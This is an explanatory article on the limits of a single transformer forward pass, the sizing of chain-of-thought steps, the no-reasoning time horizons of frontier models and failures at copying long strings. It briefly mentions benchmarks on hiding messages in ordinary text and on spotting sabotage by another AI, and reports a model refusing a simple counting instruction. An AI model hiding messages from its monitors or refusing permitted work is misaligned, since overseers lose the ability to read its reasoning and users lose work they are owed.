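# When a Single Step in a Chain of Thought Is Too Hard for One Forward Pass

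## What a reasoning step is and what one forward pass supplies

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) writes out intermediate work before it answers. This written work is the *chain of thought*, and the model can read it back as it continues. The chain can run to many thousands of words, but the computation behind each word does not grow with it, because the model produces each piece in one run through a fixed stack of layers. If a piece needs more computation than one run provides, the model gets it wrong or gets it right only some of the time. Splitting a problem into steps therefore helps only if each step is small enough for one run.

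### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A fixed procedure first splits a language model's input text into *tokens*, which can be short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks, or groups of a few digits. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and updates all the vectors in a series of *layers*, several dozen in most current models. Each layer first applies *attention*, in which each position gathers information from other positions. The model computes a score for every candidate position, and those with higher scores contribute more. A small feedforward network then transforms each vector on its own. This design is called the transformer.

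In these models, attention lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one. The run from the text so far to one new token is a *forward pass*. The program then appends the new token and starts the next pass on the longer text.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) formalize this procedure with a *next-token map* M, which takes any text to a single token. Given an input w, the model generates the chain U₁U₂…Uₘ if M(wU₁…Uₖ₋₁) = Uₖ for every k. The map stays the same throughout the chain because the model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while it writes. So a chain of thought solves a problem only if this one map gives the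 right token at every point, and each token must be computable in one pass from the input and the tokens written so far.

### Steps are not tokens

A *step* is a stretch of the chain that carries out one operation. For example, adding one column, written as "7 + 8 + 1 = 16, write 6, carry 1", is one step but takes more than a dozen tokens. Most of the forward passes that produce it are easy because they copy a digit or continue a formula. The arithmetic happens in the pass that produces the token after the equals sign. A model could also write the sum of two ten-digit numbers directly. That single step would cover ten columns, and the first digit may depend on a carry from the rightmost column. *Step size* is how much of the problem one step covers, so a finer decomposition has more, smaller steps.

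A forward pass can do almost no computation if the chain can be arbitrarily long. In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) replaced the transformer with one artificial neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. They proved that this neuron, run repeatedly on its own output, can reproduce any feedforward circuit of s gates in on the order of s² steps. A circuit of a thousand gates therefore takes on the order of a million steps.

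Two chains for the same problem can also require different computations from a pass. In the *parity* problem, the task is to decide whether a string such as 1101001 has an even or odd number of ones. The obvious chain records the running result after each bit: 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. Each token depends only on the previous result and the next unread bit, but to write the fourth token, for example, the model has to work out that three are already there and fetch the fourth bit of the input. Kraus and colleagues constructed a chain that avoids this difficulty. It alternates "even, odd, even, odd, even" and stops as soon as it has more words than the input has ones; the last word is the answer. Each pass compares these two counts and doesn't have to locate a particular bit.

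### Serial depth, bandwidth and lookup

A pass can run short of three things:

- *Serial depth*, the number of operations that can happen one after another. Example: follow fifty pointers through a table, where each entry holds the index of the next.
- *Bandwidth*, the amount of information about earlier text that can reach the position where the next token forms. Example: decide whether a thousand ballots contain more yes than no.
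- *Lookup*, the ability to find the right earlier token. Example: give the 347th digit of a long string in which many stretches look alike.

A forward pass gets its serial depth from its layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) depicts text running from left to right and layers from bottom to top, with information moving right and up but never down. If a situation changes with every sentence and each new situation depends on the one before, each update happens in a higher layer than the last, until the layers run out. In the paper's example, a story about a man with a fishing pole mentions a "bank". A model may settle on "river bank" only in its middle layers, so the lower layers at later words can't use that result.

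Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, in a standard transformer, a result from the late layers can get back to the early layers only through the chain of thought. Once the model has written the result in tokens, the first layer of the next pass can use it.

The shortest sequence of dependent operations that can solve a problem determines how much depth it needs, and this may be far shorter than the sequence of events in the problem. For example, the parity of sixteen bits takes only four rounds if the model combines the bits into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on.

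Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured depth as the longest path of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculated an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log₂T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662, so text length accounts for less than 3% of the total. The bound does not mean that a pass can perform eleven thousand reasoning operations, because a single sum over thousands of numbers adds a dozen or more elementary operations to the path, and a pass contains many such sums in a row.

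The serial computation available in one forward pass has grown slowly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) used a similar measure and found that across open models it closely follows the number of layers and has risen little in recent years. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's present frontier models within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, released in 2023. Developers have instead increased serial computation by letting models write more. Looped transformers and latent-reasoning models are exceptions. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. Latent-reasoning models pass vectors instead of words from one pass to the next, so their depth grows with the number of hidden steps.

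### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory describes the depth limit independently of any particular model. A *threshold gate* outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. A threshold circuit arranges these gates in layers, and the gates within a layer work in parallel. The class *TC0* (constant-depth threshold circuits) contains the problems that such circuits can solve using a fixed number of layers for inputs of any length and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length.

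*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) builds on a 2023 proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. Parity is in TC0, but if standard conjectures hold, evaluating a nested formula of trues and falses is not, nor is tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. A chain of thought lifts the limit because it can work through a circuit gate by gate, in a number of steps proportional to the number of gates.

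But TC0 describes what happens as inputs grow without bound, so it does not settle whether a given model can handle a string of forty items. A problem in TC0 can also be hard in practice. A single threshold gate can decide whether a string has more ones than zeros (*majority*). Yet *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and contemporary Claude and Gemini models did no better than guessing on such problems at length 200 when they had to answer without a chain of thought.

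### The bounded attention prefix oracle

Schnabel and colleagues explain these failures by a shortage of bandwidth, which they formalized as the *bounded attention prefix oracle*, or BAPO. Cut the text at any point into a prefix and a suffix. Three functions then divide the work:

1. The prefix oracle f receives only the prefix and returns a summary of *a* bits.
2. The attention function g receives the suffix and one prefix token at a time, together with its position, and decides whether that token matters. At most *b* prefix tokens get through.
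3. The suffix oracle h receives the *a* bits, the *b* tokens and the whole suffix, and returns the answer.

An (a, b)-BAPO solves a problem only if its answer is correct for every input and every cut position. The prefix oracle has no access to the suffix because attention runs only backwards. What the model computes at an early position can't depend on later text, so the result has to work for every possible continuation. A problem is *BAPO-easy* if some fixed a and b suffice for inputs of any length.

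Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, work through two easy cases. For parity, f returns one bit, the parity of the prefix, and h combines it with the suffix, so a = 1 and b = 0. To fetch the token at a given index, g passes on only the token whose position matches, so a = 0 and b = 1. Majority is harder because f has to pass on a count, which takes about log₂n bits for a string of n bits. Schnabel and colleagues proved that no fixed number of bits is enough, even if b grows almost as fast as the string. For a 200-bit string the count fits in eight bits, far less than a vector of thousands of numbers can hold, and they do not know why models fail to pass it on.

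Chain of thought can be modeled as a BAPO applied repeatedly to its own growing output. Schnabel and colleagues proved that a = 2 and b = 3 are then enough for any problem that a computer can decide. Their construction simulates the computer and writes out its entire memory after each operation. Any such problem can therefore be broken into small steps, but there may be impractically many of them. Tomlinson and colleagues have since proved lower bounds on the number of steps for some problems.

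BAPO isolates bandwidth by relaxing the other limits. Its functions have unlimited computing power, which removes the limit on depth, and exact positions, which remove most of the difficulty of lookup. Tomlinson and colleagues found a loophole in these assumptions. If the chain first copies out the input a second time, one side of any cut contains a complete copy, so a one-bit BAPO can solve every yes-or-no problem. They closed the loophole with a stricter version in which the prefix summary must itself be computable under the same limits. BAPO-hardness is therefore good evidence that a step is too hard for one forward pass, but a BAPO-easy step may still fail because the model lacks depth or cannot find the right token.

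Attention in real models finds earlier tokens in two ways. *Lookup by content* matches the words around the target, and *lookup by position* uses the target's index or its distance from a marker. Lookup by content fails when several places match equally well, such as when a variable has been assigned six values and only the latest counts. Lookup by position becomes unreliable in texts longer than those the model saw in training. Kraus and colleagues identify copying and retrieving the latest occurrence as the two main obstacles to chains that keep working as they get longer.

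### Expressible, learnable, reliable

Saying that a model "can" do a step could mean three things. A step is *expressible* if some setting of the weights computes it in one pass. It is *learnable* if training finds such a setting. It is *reliable* to the extent that the trained model gets it right.

Parity shows the gap between the first two. It lies in TC0, needs only one bit of bandwidth, and researchers have presented transformer weights that compute it, but ordinary training fails to find such weights. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, attribute this failure to the fact that flipping any single bit of any input flips the answer. They proved that the weights that compute functions of this sort have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so a random starting point almost surely misses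 them. With majority, flipping one bit leaves the answer unchanged on many inputs, and transformers trained on it do learn it, although large general-purpose models fail at it without a chain of thought.

The contents of the training data also matter. Magen and colleagues showed that their single neuron can be learned efficiently from complete chains of thought. Learning it from final answers alone is computationally hard under a standard cryptographic assumption. A model may also learn to solve a problem only at the lengths in its training set. Earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal, among others, established that a transformer with chain of thought can in principle carry out any computation. But Kraus and colleagues proved that with a fixed vocabulary and the usual positional encodings, the chains a transformer can learn to extend reliably to greater lengths solve only problems in TC0.

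How reliably a model performs a step has to be measured, and the result depends partly on the model's habits. In tests by Tomlinson and colleagues, GPT-5.2 solved majority almost perfectly with its internal reasoning on. With that reasoning off and an explicit instruction to count the ones step by step, it often refused or jumped to a wrong total, even though a sequence of easy steps was available.

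### How errors multiply

The *per-step error rate* is the probability that one step is wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. Suppose a solution needs N steps, each fails with probability ε, and the failures are independent. The chance that every step is right is (1 − ε)^N, which is never more than e^(−εN), as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 100-step solution is entirely right about 37% of the time. The chance drops below one half at 69 steps and to about one in 23,000 at a thousand steps. For a million-step solution to have an even chance of being entirely right, the per-step error rate must be below seven in ten million.

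By the same rule, splitting every step in two doubles N, so it helps only if the per-step error rate falls by more than about half. Replacing one hard operation with two easy ones readily meets this condition, but splitting an operation the model already performs well may not.

The assumption that steps fail independently is doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula that always holds, in which the chain's chance of success is the product of the factors (1 − λₜ), where λₜ is the chance that step t fails given that no earlier step has. The 37% figure assumes that λₜ is 1% at every step. A cruder bound also avoids assuming independence. If each step fails with probability at most ε, given what came before it, the whole chain fails with probability at most Nε. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a bound of this kind. For a hundred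 steps, it guarantees at least 90% success at an error rate of 0.1% but gives no guarantee at 1%.

In measured chains, errors depend on earlier steps. In the reasoning traces behind *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a step went wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. The error rate also rose with depth, from a fitted starting value of 2.0%. A rising error rate makes long chains fail sooner than the simple product predicts. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better than the product, since it can reach the right answer despite an error along the way. The experiments on long puzzles and program traces, described later, test how far the independence assumption holds.

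## How much frontier models can do in one pass

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR let models write as much as needed. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al., 2026) applies the same measure to models that had to answer without a chain of thought.

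### The no-reasoning time horizon

The study covered 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in ordinary text. Special prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing reasoning before the answer. The headline figures come from the benchmarks with short answers, because a longer answer takes many passes and a model can reason inside it, for instance in code comments.

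The team rated the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs with pencil, paper and a calculator. They had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of measured ones. The second was the number of tokens in the shortest successful attempt by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which tried each question eight times with its chain of thought. The team excluded questions that o3-mini never solved.

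For each model, the team then fitted a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) to the success rate against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the curve 10,000 times on resampled benchmarks, questions and runs. This estimate includes the noise in human times but not in token counts.

GPT-5.5's one-pass horizon is about 3 minutes of human time (95% interval 50 seconds to 62 minutes), or 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Since 2019 the one-pass time horizon has doubled every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691) and the token horizon every 437 days (341 to 571). With a chain of thought, the horizon on software tasks has doubled every 182 days. The trends with and without a chain of thought separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most progress since then has come from written reasoning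 rather than from more reasoning per pass.

Dropping any single model, or keeping only questions with measured human times, changed the trend little. The team notes that some benchmarks partly test recall, so the horizon doesn't measure reasoning alone. It also notes that reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, and the unfamiliar format may lower their scores, so it treats its figures as a lower bound.

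### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute has since tested two newer models, using only competition mathematics. It found a horizon of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, but warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results and the warning.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), by the team that measured GPT-5.5, reports Astra's results on 37 of the team's benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard questions to determine the fitted curve. The plain fit on short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours, which the team didn't believe. They added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would score zero on them, and the estimate fell to 18.7 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, but it depends heavily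 on the imaginary tasks. Among the 16 benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, the median horizon is 2 to 3 minutes, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in another AI's actions.

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Subramani wrote 24 new questions, most of which chain several facts, and ran each at least 20 times with no reasoning tokens. For one question, a model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra always got it right, and Sol got it right 30% of the time. When the question describes Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra drops to 70% and Sol to 0%. When the question also replaces the Danube's name with "the longest river through Einstein's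 birthplace", Astra drops to 20%. Subramani puts the limit at roughly four or five such links for Astra when some of the facts are rare, and two or three for Sol. A person who knows the facts would need less than two minutes for the questions Astra misses, so the half-hour figure for competition mathematics doesn't carry over to every kind of task.

It is unclear why Astra improved so much. According to press reports that OpenAI has not confirmed, it is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once per token. Subramani suspects that looping matters a great deal, because it lets a result from the late layers reach the early layers without passing through text, and the model may recall a further fact there. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (2026), thinks Astra is probably looped but credits most of its performance to better training methods and data.

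### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A model can do more before its first answer token if the prompt is longer, even when the extra text is meaningless. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested this on 907 fairly easy competition problems, most of them from a contest for American middle schools. Each model saw ten worked examples of the format and then had to answer with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted after the problem. Rows of dots, Latin placeholder text, and stating the problem five times worked about as well.

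The gain was larger on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, where counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59%. Older models such as GPT-4 gained nothing. Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the same arithmetic from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem instead raised it to 68%.

The filler carries no information, but the model runs all its layers at every filler position. It can work on part of the problem at each one, and the final position then collects the results by attention. Repeating the problem has a further advantage. Attention runs only backwards, so the model can't use a question at the end of a long problem while reading the first copy, but it can while reading the second. Both methods let the model do more computation in parallel but add no layers, so the longest sequence of dependent operations stays the same.

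Greenblatt cautions that the whole effect could come from arithmetic, which limits models even on word problems. Repeating the problem lengthens the tasks models can solve, measured by how long they take humans, by a factor of about 1.3. Adding 500 counting tokens also raised Astra's score on the competition problems from 77% to 89%. The routine words of a step in a chain of thought probably help in the same way, because a step that restates its operands before giving a result has more positions to compute in than a bare result.

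### From a horizon to a usable step

A step that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for a long chain, because ten such steps all succeed only about once in a thousand tries. For an even chance of getting N steps right, each must succeed with probability 0.5^(1/N), which is 93.3% for ten steps and 99.3% for a hundred.

The fit for Astra shows how much shorter such reliable tasks are. With the imaginary benchmarks included, its success rate on a task of t minutes is 1 / (1 + (t/18.7)^0.554). Solving for t gives:

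| Steps in the chain | Success needed per step | Task length at that success rate | Total human time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 18.7 minutes | 18.7 minutes |
| 2 | 70.7% | 3.8 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| 10 | 93.3% | 10 seconds | 1.6 minutes |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.14 seconds | 14 seconds |

The last row lies far outside the data, since no benchmark contains tasks of a seventh of a second. Taken literally, the table also implies that splitting a task makes things worse, which the success of written reasoning contradicts. The curve is misleading because it pools very different tasks. Astra got all the arithmetic right but only 31% of the sudoku questions and 15% of the KenKen ones. Its answers also hardly varied between runs, so a 50% success rate mostly reflects a mixture of questions that it reliably gets right and questions that it reliably gets wrong. A good chain consists of steps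 that the model reliably gets right. A single *hard step*, one that the model consistently gets wrong although the rest of the task is easy for it, can still make the chain fail, and trying again won't help.

Human time is therefore a poor unit for step size, and a horizon is best read as a limit on what a model can sometimes do in one pass. Each operation needs its own test, with many trials, to show whether it is safe to use as a step. Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions on a benchmark of up to ten successive lookups, but a model with a true error rate of 0.3% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. At that error rate, a 231-step chain has only an even chance of containing no errors.

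### Reasoning depth per layer

In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on how many dependent lookups a model can do with a given number of attention layers. Their prompt lists pairs such as (1,2), (2,3), (3,4) in any order and then gives a starting symbol. Starting from 1, one reasoning step leads to 2 and two steps lead to 3. With L attention layers, the maximum number of steps is between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2. The maximum is therefore three or four steps with three layers, and between 511 and 9,841 with ten.

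The growth is exponential because the model can join stretches from anywhere in the chain instead of following it from the start. The first layer joins the two halves of each pair. In every later layer, when two positions hold a common symbol, the later one can merge the earlier one's stretch with its own, so stretches at least double in length. If the pairs are in a favorable order, a position can extend its stretch at both ends at once, which triples the length.

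The proof assumes that information moves only by these matching rules and that each vector has room for everything it collects. To test the result, Tian and colleagues trained three-layer transformers and evaluated them on pairs that had not occurred in training. The models solved three-step problems perfectly. On four-step problems their overall accuracy was 46%, with about 90% when the order was favorable (the third pair came after both the second and the fourth) and about 20% otherwise. On five-step problems it was 25%.

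By this formula, a model with dozens of layers could follow millions of links, yet Astra struggles with five of Subramani's. This is partly because Tian's prompts list every link, so the model can start merging links everywhere in the chain at once. Subramani's questions name only the starting point, and the model must recall the rest from its weights. It can't look up the airport's name before it has identified the city, so it must do these lookups one after another.

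### The ceiling of a task

Some tasks don't allow such merging at any length. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's *ceiling* as the highest accuracy that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it, averaged over inputs of a given length. They assume a transformer with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Any procedure that runs such a model a constant number of times is itself a circuit of this kind, so it can't beat the ceiling. Three theorems follow:

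- *Necessity*: if someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below.
- *Depth*: if a procedure of constant depth could write chains nearly indistinguishable from the model's, the model's accuracy could exceed the ceiling only by about as much as the two sets of chains differ.
- *Locality*: once the chain ends, a circuit of constant depth can read the answer from the input and the chain at least as accurately as the model does.

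Looping the layers a fixed number of times does not raise the limit on what one forward pass can compute, but a longer chain of thought can let a model solve more problems. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that if the number of steps r is at least the input length, raising it to r^(1+ε), for any positive ε, always makes new problems solvable.

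The main test case of He and colleagues is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60. The model must name the single rearrangement equivalent to the whole sequence. If the standard conjectures about threshold circuits hold, accuracy in one forward pass on long sequences can barely exceed guessing, which is right 1/60 of the time. Small transformers that wrote the running result after every rearrangement solved every length up to 128. When filler replaced their chains, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Without a chain, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements, even though training had shown them the correct running result at every position. Across these three sizes, the range grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

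He and colleagues trained models to write only every k-th running result, so that each step covered k elements. The models did no better than guessing unless each step covered a single element. Too few layers can't explain the failures at small k, since a four-layer model tracked about 30 elements in one pass when its training corrected it at every element. Training on coarser chains failed to teach the models a step that their layers could have computed. A later section describes changes to training that can increase how much a model does in one pass.

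The theorems hold only for sufficiently long inputs and don't give the length at which the ceiling takes effect. Real models often fail on much shorter inputs. Open Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3% without a chain of thought, even on sequences of four, when given the same task in words with the full table of rearrangements. A two-layer transformer has more than enough depth for a sequence of four, so these failures must come from something other than the ceiling. With its full chain, the largest model reached 62% at length four and 29% at length eight.

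## Copying a long string exactly

Copying a string splits the work into the smallest steps a chain of thought can have, since each forward pass writes one token and has nothing to calculate. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any fixed length of text, a circuit of constant depth can pick the next token of a copy, so a model has far more layers than the task requires. Models still make mistakes when they copy long strings because they look up the wrong token. Longer reasoning also depends on lookup, because many tokens in a chain of thought repeat earlier information, such as an operand, a previous result, or the positions of the pieces in a puzzle.

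After a model has copied k tokens of an L-token string, the next pass has to find token k + 1 of the source and return it. When k equals L, there is no such token, and the pass has to end the output instead. If the prompt has an end marker after the source string, the model can use the same lookup to stop, because the marker is at position L + 1.

### Lookup by content

Transformers often find their place in the source by matching nearby tokens. They do this with *induction heads*, a type of attention head. Each attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer. The mechanism takes two layers. In the first, each position collects the tokens just before it. In the second, the last position searches for an earlier position whose preceding tokens match the end of the copy, and returns the token there. If the copy so far ends in "q u i", the head finds "q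 u i" in the source and returns the letter that follows.

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) constructed a two-layer transformer that copies this way by matching the last n tokens. They proved that its error rate is at most the probability that a string contains the same stretch of n tokens twice. For a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D symbols, that probability is below L²/Dⁿ. Six-letter matches are therefore enough to copy random strings of 1,000 English letters with a failure rate under 0.4%. For random strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, the bound falls below 1% only when the matches are at least 27 symbols long.

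The difficulty already appears in a short string. Take the source "a b c a b d" and a model that matches on the last two tokens:

| Copy so far | Where the last two tokens occur in the source | Next token by content | Next token by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b | 1–2 and 4–5 | c or d | position 3: c |
| a b c | 2–3 | a | position 4: a |
| a b c a | 3–4 | b | position 5: b |
| a b c a b | 1–2 and 4–5 | c or d | position 6: d |
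| a b c a b d | 5–6 | end | position 7: end |

If the model picks d in the first row, it stops after "a b d" and omits half the string. If it picks c in the fourth row, it repeats "a b c" and may keep doing so indefinitely. Matching on three tokens solves this example because "c a b" occurs only once. But for any fixed match length, some strings have longer repeats. In a run of 300 b's, for example, all stretches of the same length are identical.

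Trained models have this weakness too. Jelassi and colleagues' transformers failed to copy strings with duplicated stretches once the duplicates became too long for the models to distinguish by matching.

### Lookup by position

Lookup by position returns token k + 1 whatever surrounds it, so repetition doesn't affect it, but the model must locate token k + 1. Most current models use *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares by angles that depend on their positions. The position part of the score then depends only on the distance between two tokens, so a head can easily learn to look 12 tokens back. With one separator between source and copy, the token to fetch is always L positions behind the last token written, where L is the string's length. A head that looks 100 tokens back therefore copies only strings of length 100. To copy strings of every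 length, the model first has to determine L.

In 2026, researchers proved that no one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on distances can copy every string of zeros and ones up to length five. Two layers with rotary encoding can copy all binary strings up to a length that grows with the permitted size of the weights. The first layer can work out each token's place relative to the markers around the source, and the second can use this to fetch the right token. So any modern model can express lookup by position.

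Training tends to find a different solution. The group trained transformers with 1 and 12 layers on binary strings of up to 100 tokens. Models trained only on random strings copied those perfectly but did poorly when most of the tokens were the same symbol. Training on such lopsided strings fixed this for lengths within the training range, but the models did not generalize to longer strings with any of the four standard position encodings the group tried.

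They then looked at the attention of a small rotary model as it failed on a string of 100 tokens. The first layer attended both to the markers around the source, as a model must do to measure position, and along diagonals, as induction heads do. The last layer attended to the correct source token, but also to wrong tokens at regular intervals near it. On strings longer than any in training, the attention to the markers became patchy and then broke down. The model had learned a mixture of the positional and induction methods, and it had the weaknesses of both.

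### Copying tests on frontier models

In June 2026 the same group gave copying tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. DeepSeek and Qwen ran with internal reasoning off, and Gemini ran with little of it. In one task, the models copied binary strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, encoded so that each symbol was one token for the model being tested. Every model's accuracy fell as the strings grew. In another task, the models had to write 200 to 500 measurements as a Python list. The measurements came from simulated periodic signals, such as a swinging pendulum, that repeated every 2 to 10 values.

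To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, the group fixed the string length at 1,000. They repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols until it filled the string, then flipped each symbol with a probability between 2% and 30%. With few flips, most blocks stay identical. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen copied the string less accurately when more blocks stayed intact.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary letters. They asked models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 strings at each length. One set was random, one consisted of runs of the same letter averaging about a hundred letters each, and one repeated a single letter. The models copied random text almost perfectly, but on the repetitive strings some wrote far too many letters or stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned empty answers for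 69 of 250 single-letter strings and 43 of 250 strings of runs, but for none of the random strings.

A model reads such a string as tokens, each of which can cover several letters. In one widely used tokenizer, 300 b's become 75 copies of a token for "bbbb", so the model must produce that token exactly 75 times. Neither test included GPT-6 Astra or other models from late 2026, and a later model may do better.

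### Why a model may fail to stop

Guo and colleagues offer rounding as an explanation for the overruns. Attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, and computers do this with limited precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, 256 + 1 is 256, because the format cannot represent 257. A sum that keeps growing by the same amount therefore stops changing after at most 2^p additions, where p is the number of bits per number.

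The proof applies this to a text that ends in a long run of one token and proceeds layer by layer:

1. All tokens in the run start with the same vector.
2. In the first layer, each late position in the run adds up the same earlier text, then a long block of identical contributions, then a few nearby tokens at the same distances as for its neighbors. Once the block is long enough, the sum has stopped changing, so late positions get identical results.
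3. The second layer again receives identical vectors from some point on, and the argument repeats. Each layer pushes this point back by at most 2^p tokens, plus the distance over which the position encoding still varies.
4. After the last layer, one more copy of the token makes no difference to the prediction.

Suppose the model has to copy a run of L identical letters, with L beyond this point. If it correctly writes the last letter after seeing L − 1 copies, it makes the same prediction after seeing L copies, and keeps writing that letter until its context is full. A wider model has the same problem.

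The theorem covers only models that get all their information about position from a bonus or penalty on attention scores that becomes constant at large distances. It also requires a particular order of addition. It doesn't cover rotary encoding, although the rotary models that Guo and colleagues trained also failed on long runs. With 16-bit numbers and 60 layers, the point at which saturation is guaranteed can be as late as about four million tokens. Sums often saturate much sooner than this worst case, but rounding alone has not been shown to stop a model from counting to 75. At that length, the imprecise mixture of methods seen in the attention maps is a more direct explanation.

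### Position encodings that make copying easier

If copying fails because the distance from each token to its source changes with the string's length, numbering tokens differently can fix this. The group that ran the June tests gave each token a row, which counts the line breaks so far, and a column, which counts the tokens since the last line break. If the copy starts on a new line, each token's source is in the same column one row up, whatever the string's length, so one layer is enough. A one-layer model with this encoding, trained on strings of up to 100 tokens, perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times that length.

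They also trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary web text, once with rotary encoding, once with the two-dimensional version, and once with the two alternating from layer to layer. They then fine-tuned the models to copy lopsided binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter models copied this share of strings without an error:

| String length in tokens | Rotary | Alternating | Two-dimensional |
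|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| About 2,000 | 26.8% | 73.6% | 100% |
| About 4,000 | 0% | 3.6% | 92.0% |
| About 8,000 | 0% | 0% | 61.8% |

The rotary column also shows that assuming a constant per-step error rate can be badly misleading. At 1,000 tokens, 99.6% success corresponds to about four errors per million tokens. At that rate, 99.2% of the copies at 2,000 tokens would be perfect. The measured 26.8% corresponds to a rate about 160 times as high. The model failed because each lookup became less reliable outside the lengths it was trained on, not because a longer copy offers more chances for a slip.

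On eight standard benchmarks, models with the new encoding averaged within about a point of the rotary models. The encoding depends on line breaks, and without them it is close to an ordinary encoding. A variant that learns where rows begin kept most of the advantage when the researchers used an asterisk as the separator.

Guo and colleagues use a method that works without rows. Rotary encoding changes how much weight each token gets, but this has no effect in a run of identical tokens, because they all return the same vector. So they leave position out of the attention scores and instead rotate each returned vector by an angle that depends on how far away its token is. A head that attends to the start marker then gets a vector that points in a different direction at each distance.

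A clock with 5 positions can't tell distance 3 from distance 8, but several clocks together can. Their test model has four heads in its first layer, with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13. At distance 100 from the marker, the four clocks show 0, 2, 1 and 9. At distance 101 they show 1, 3, 2 and 10. Because the periods are different primes, no combination recurs until 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 positions later. Copying then works as follows:

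1. Each source token records its distance from the start of the source.
2. Each token of the copy records its distance from the start of the copy.
3. In the second layer, the last position moves each of its clocks forward by one and attends to the source position that shows the same combination.
4. It returns the token there. After the last token of the string this is the end marker, and the model stops.

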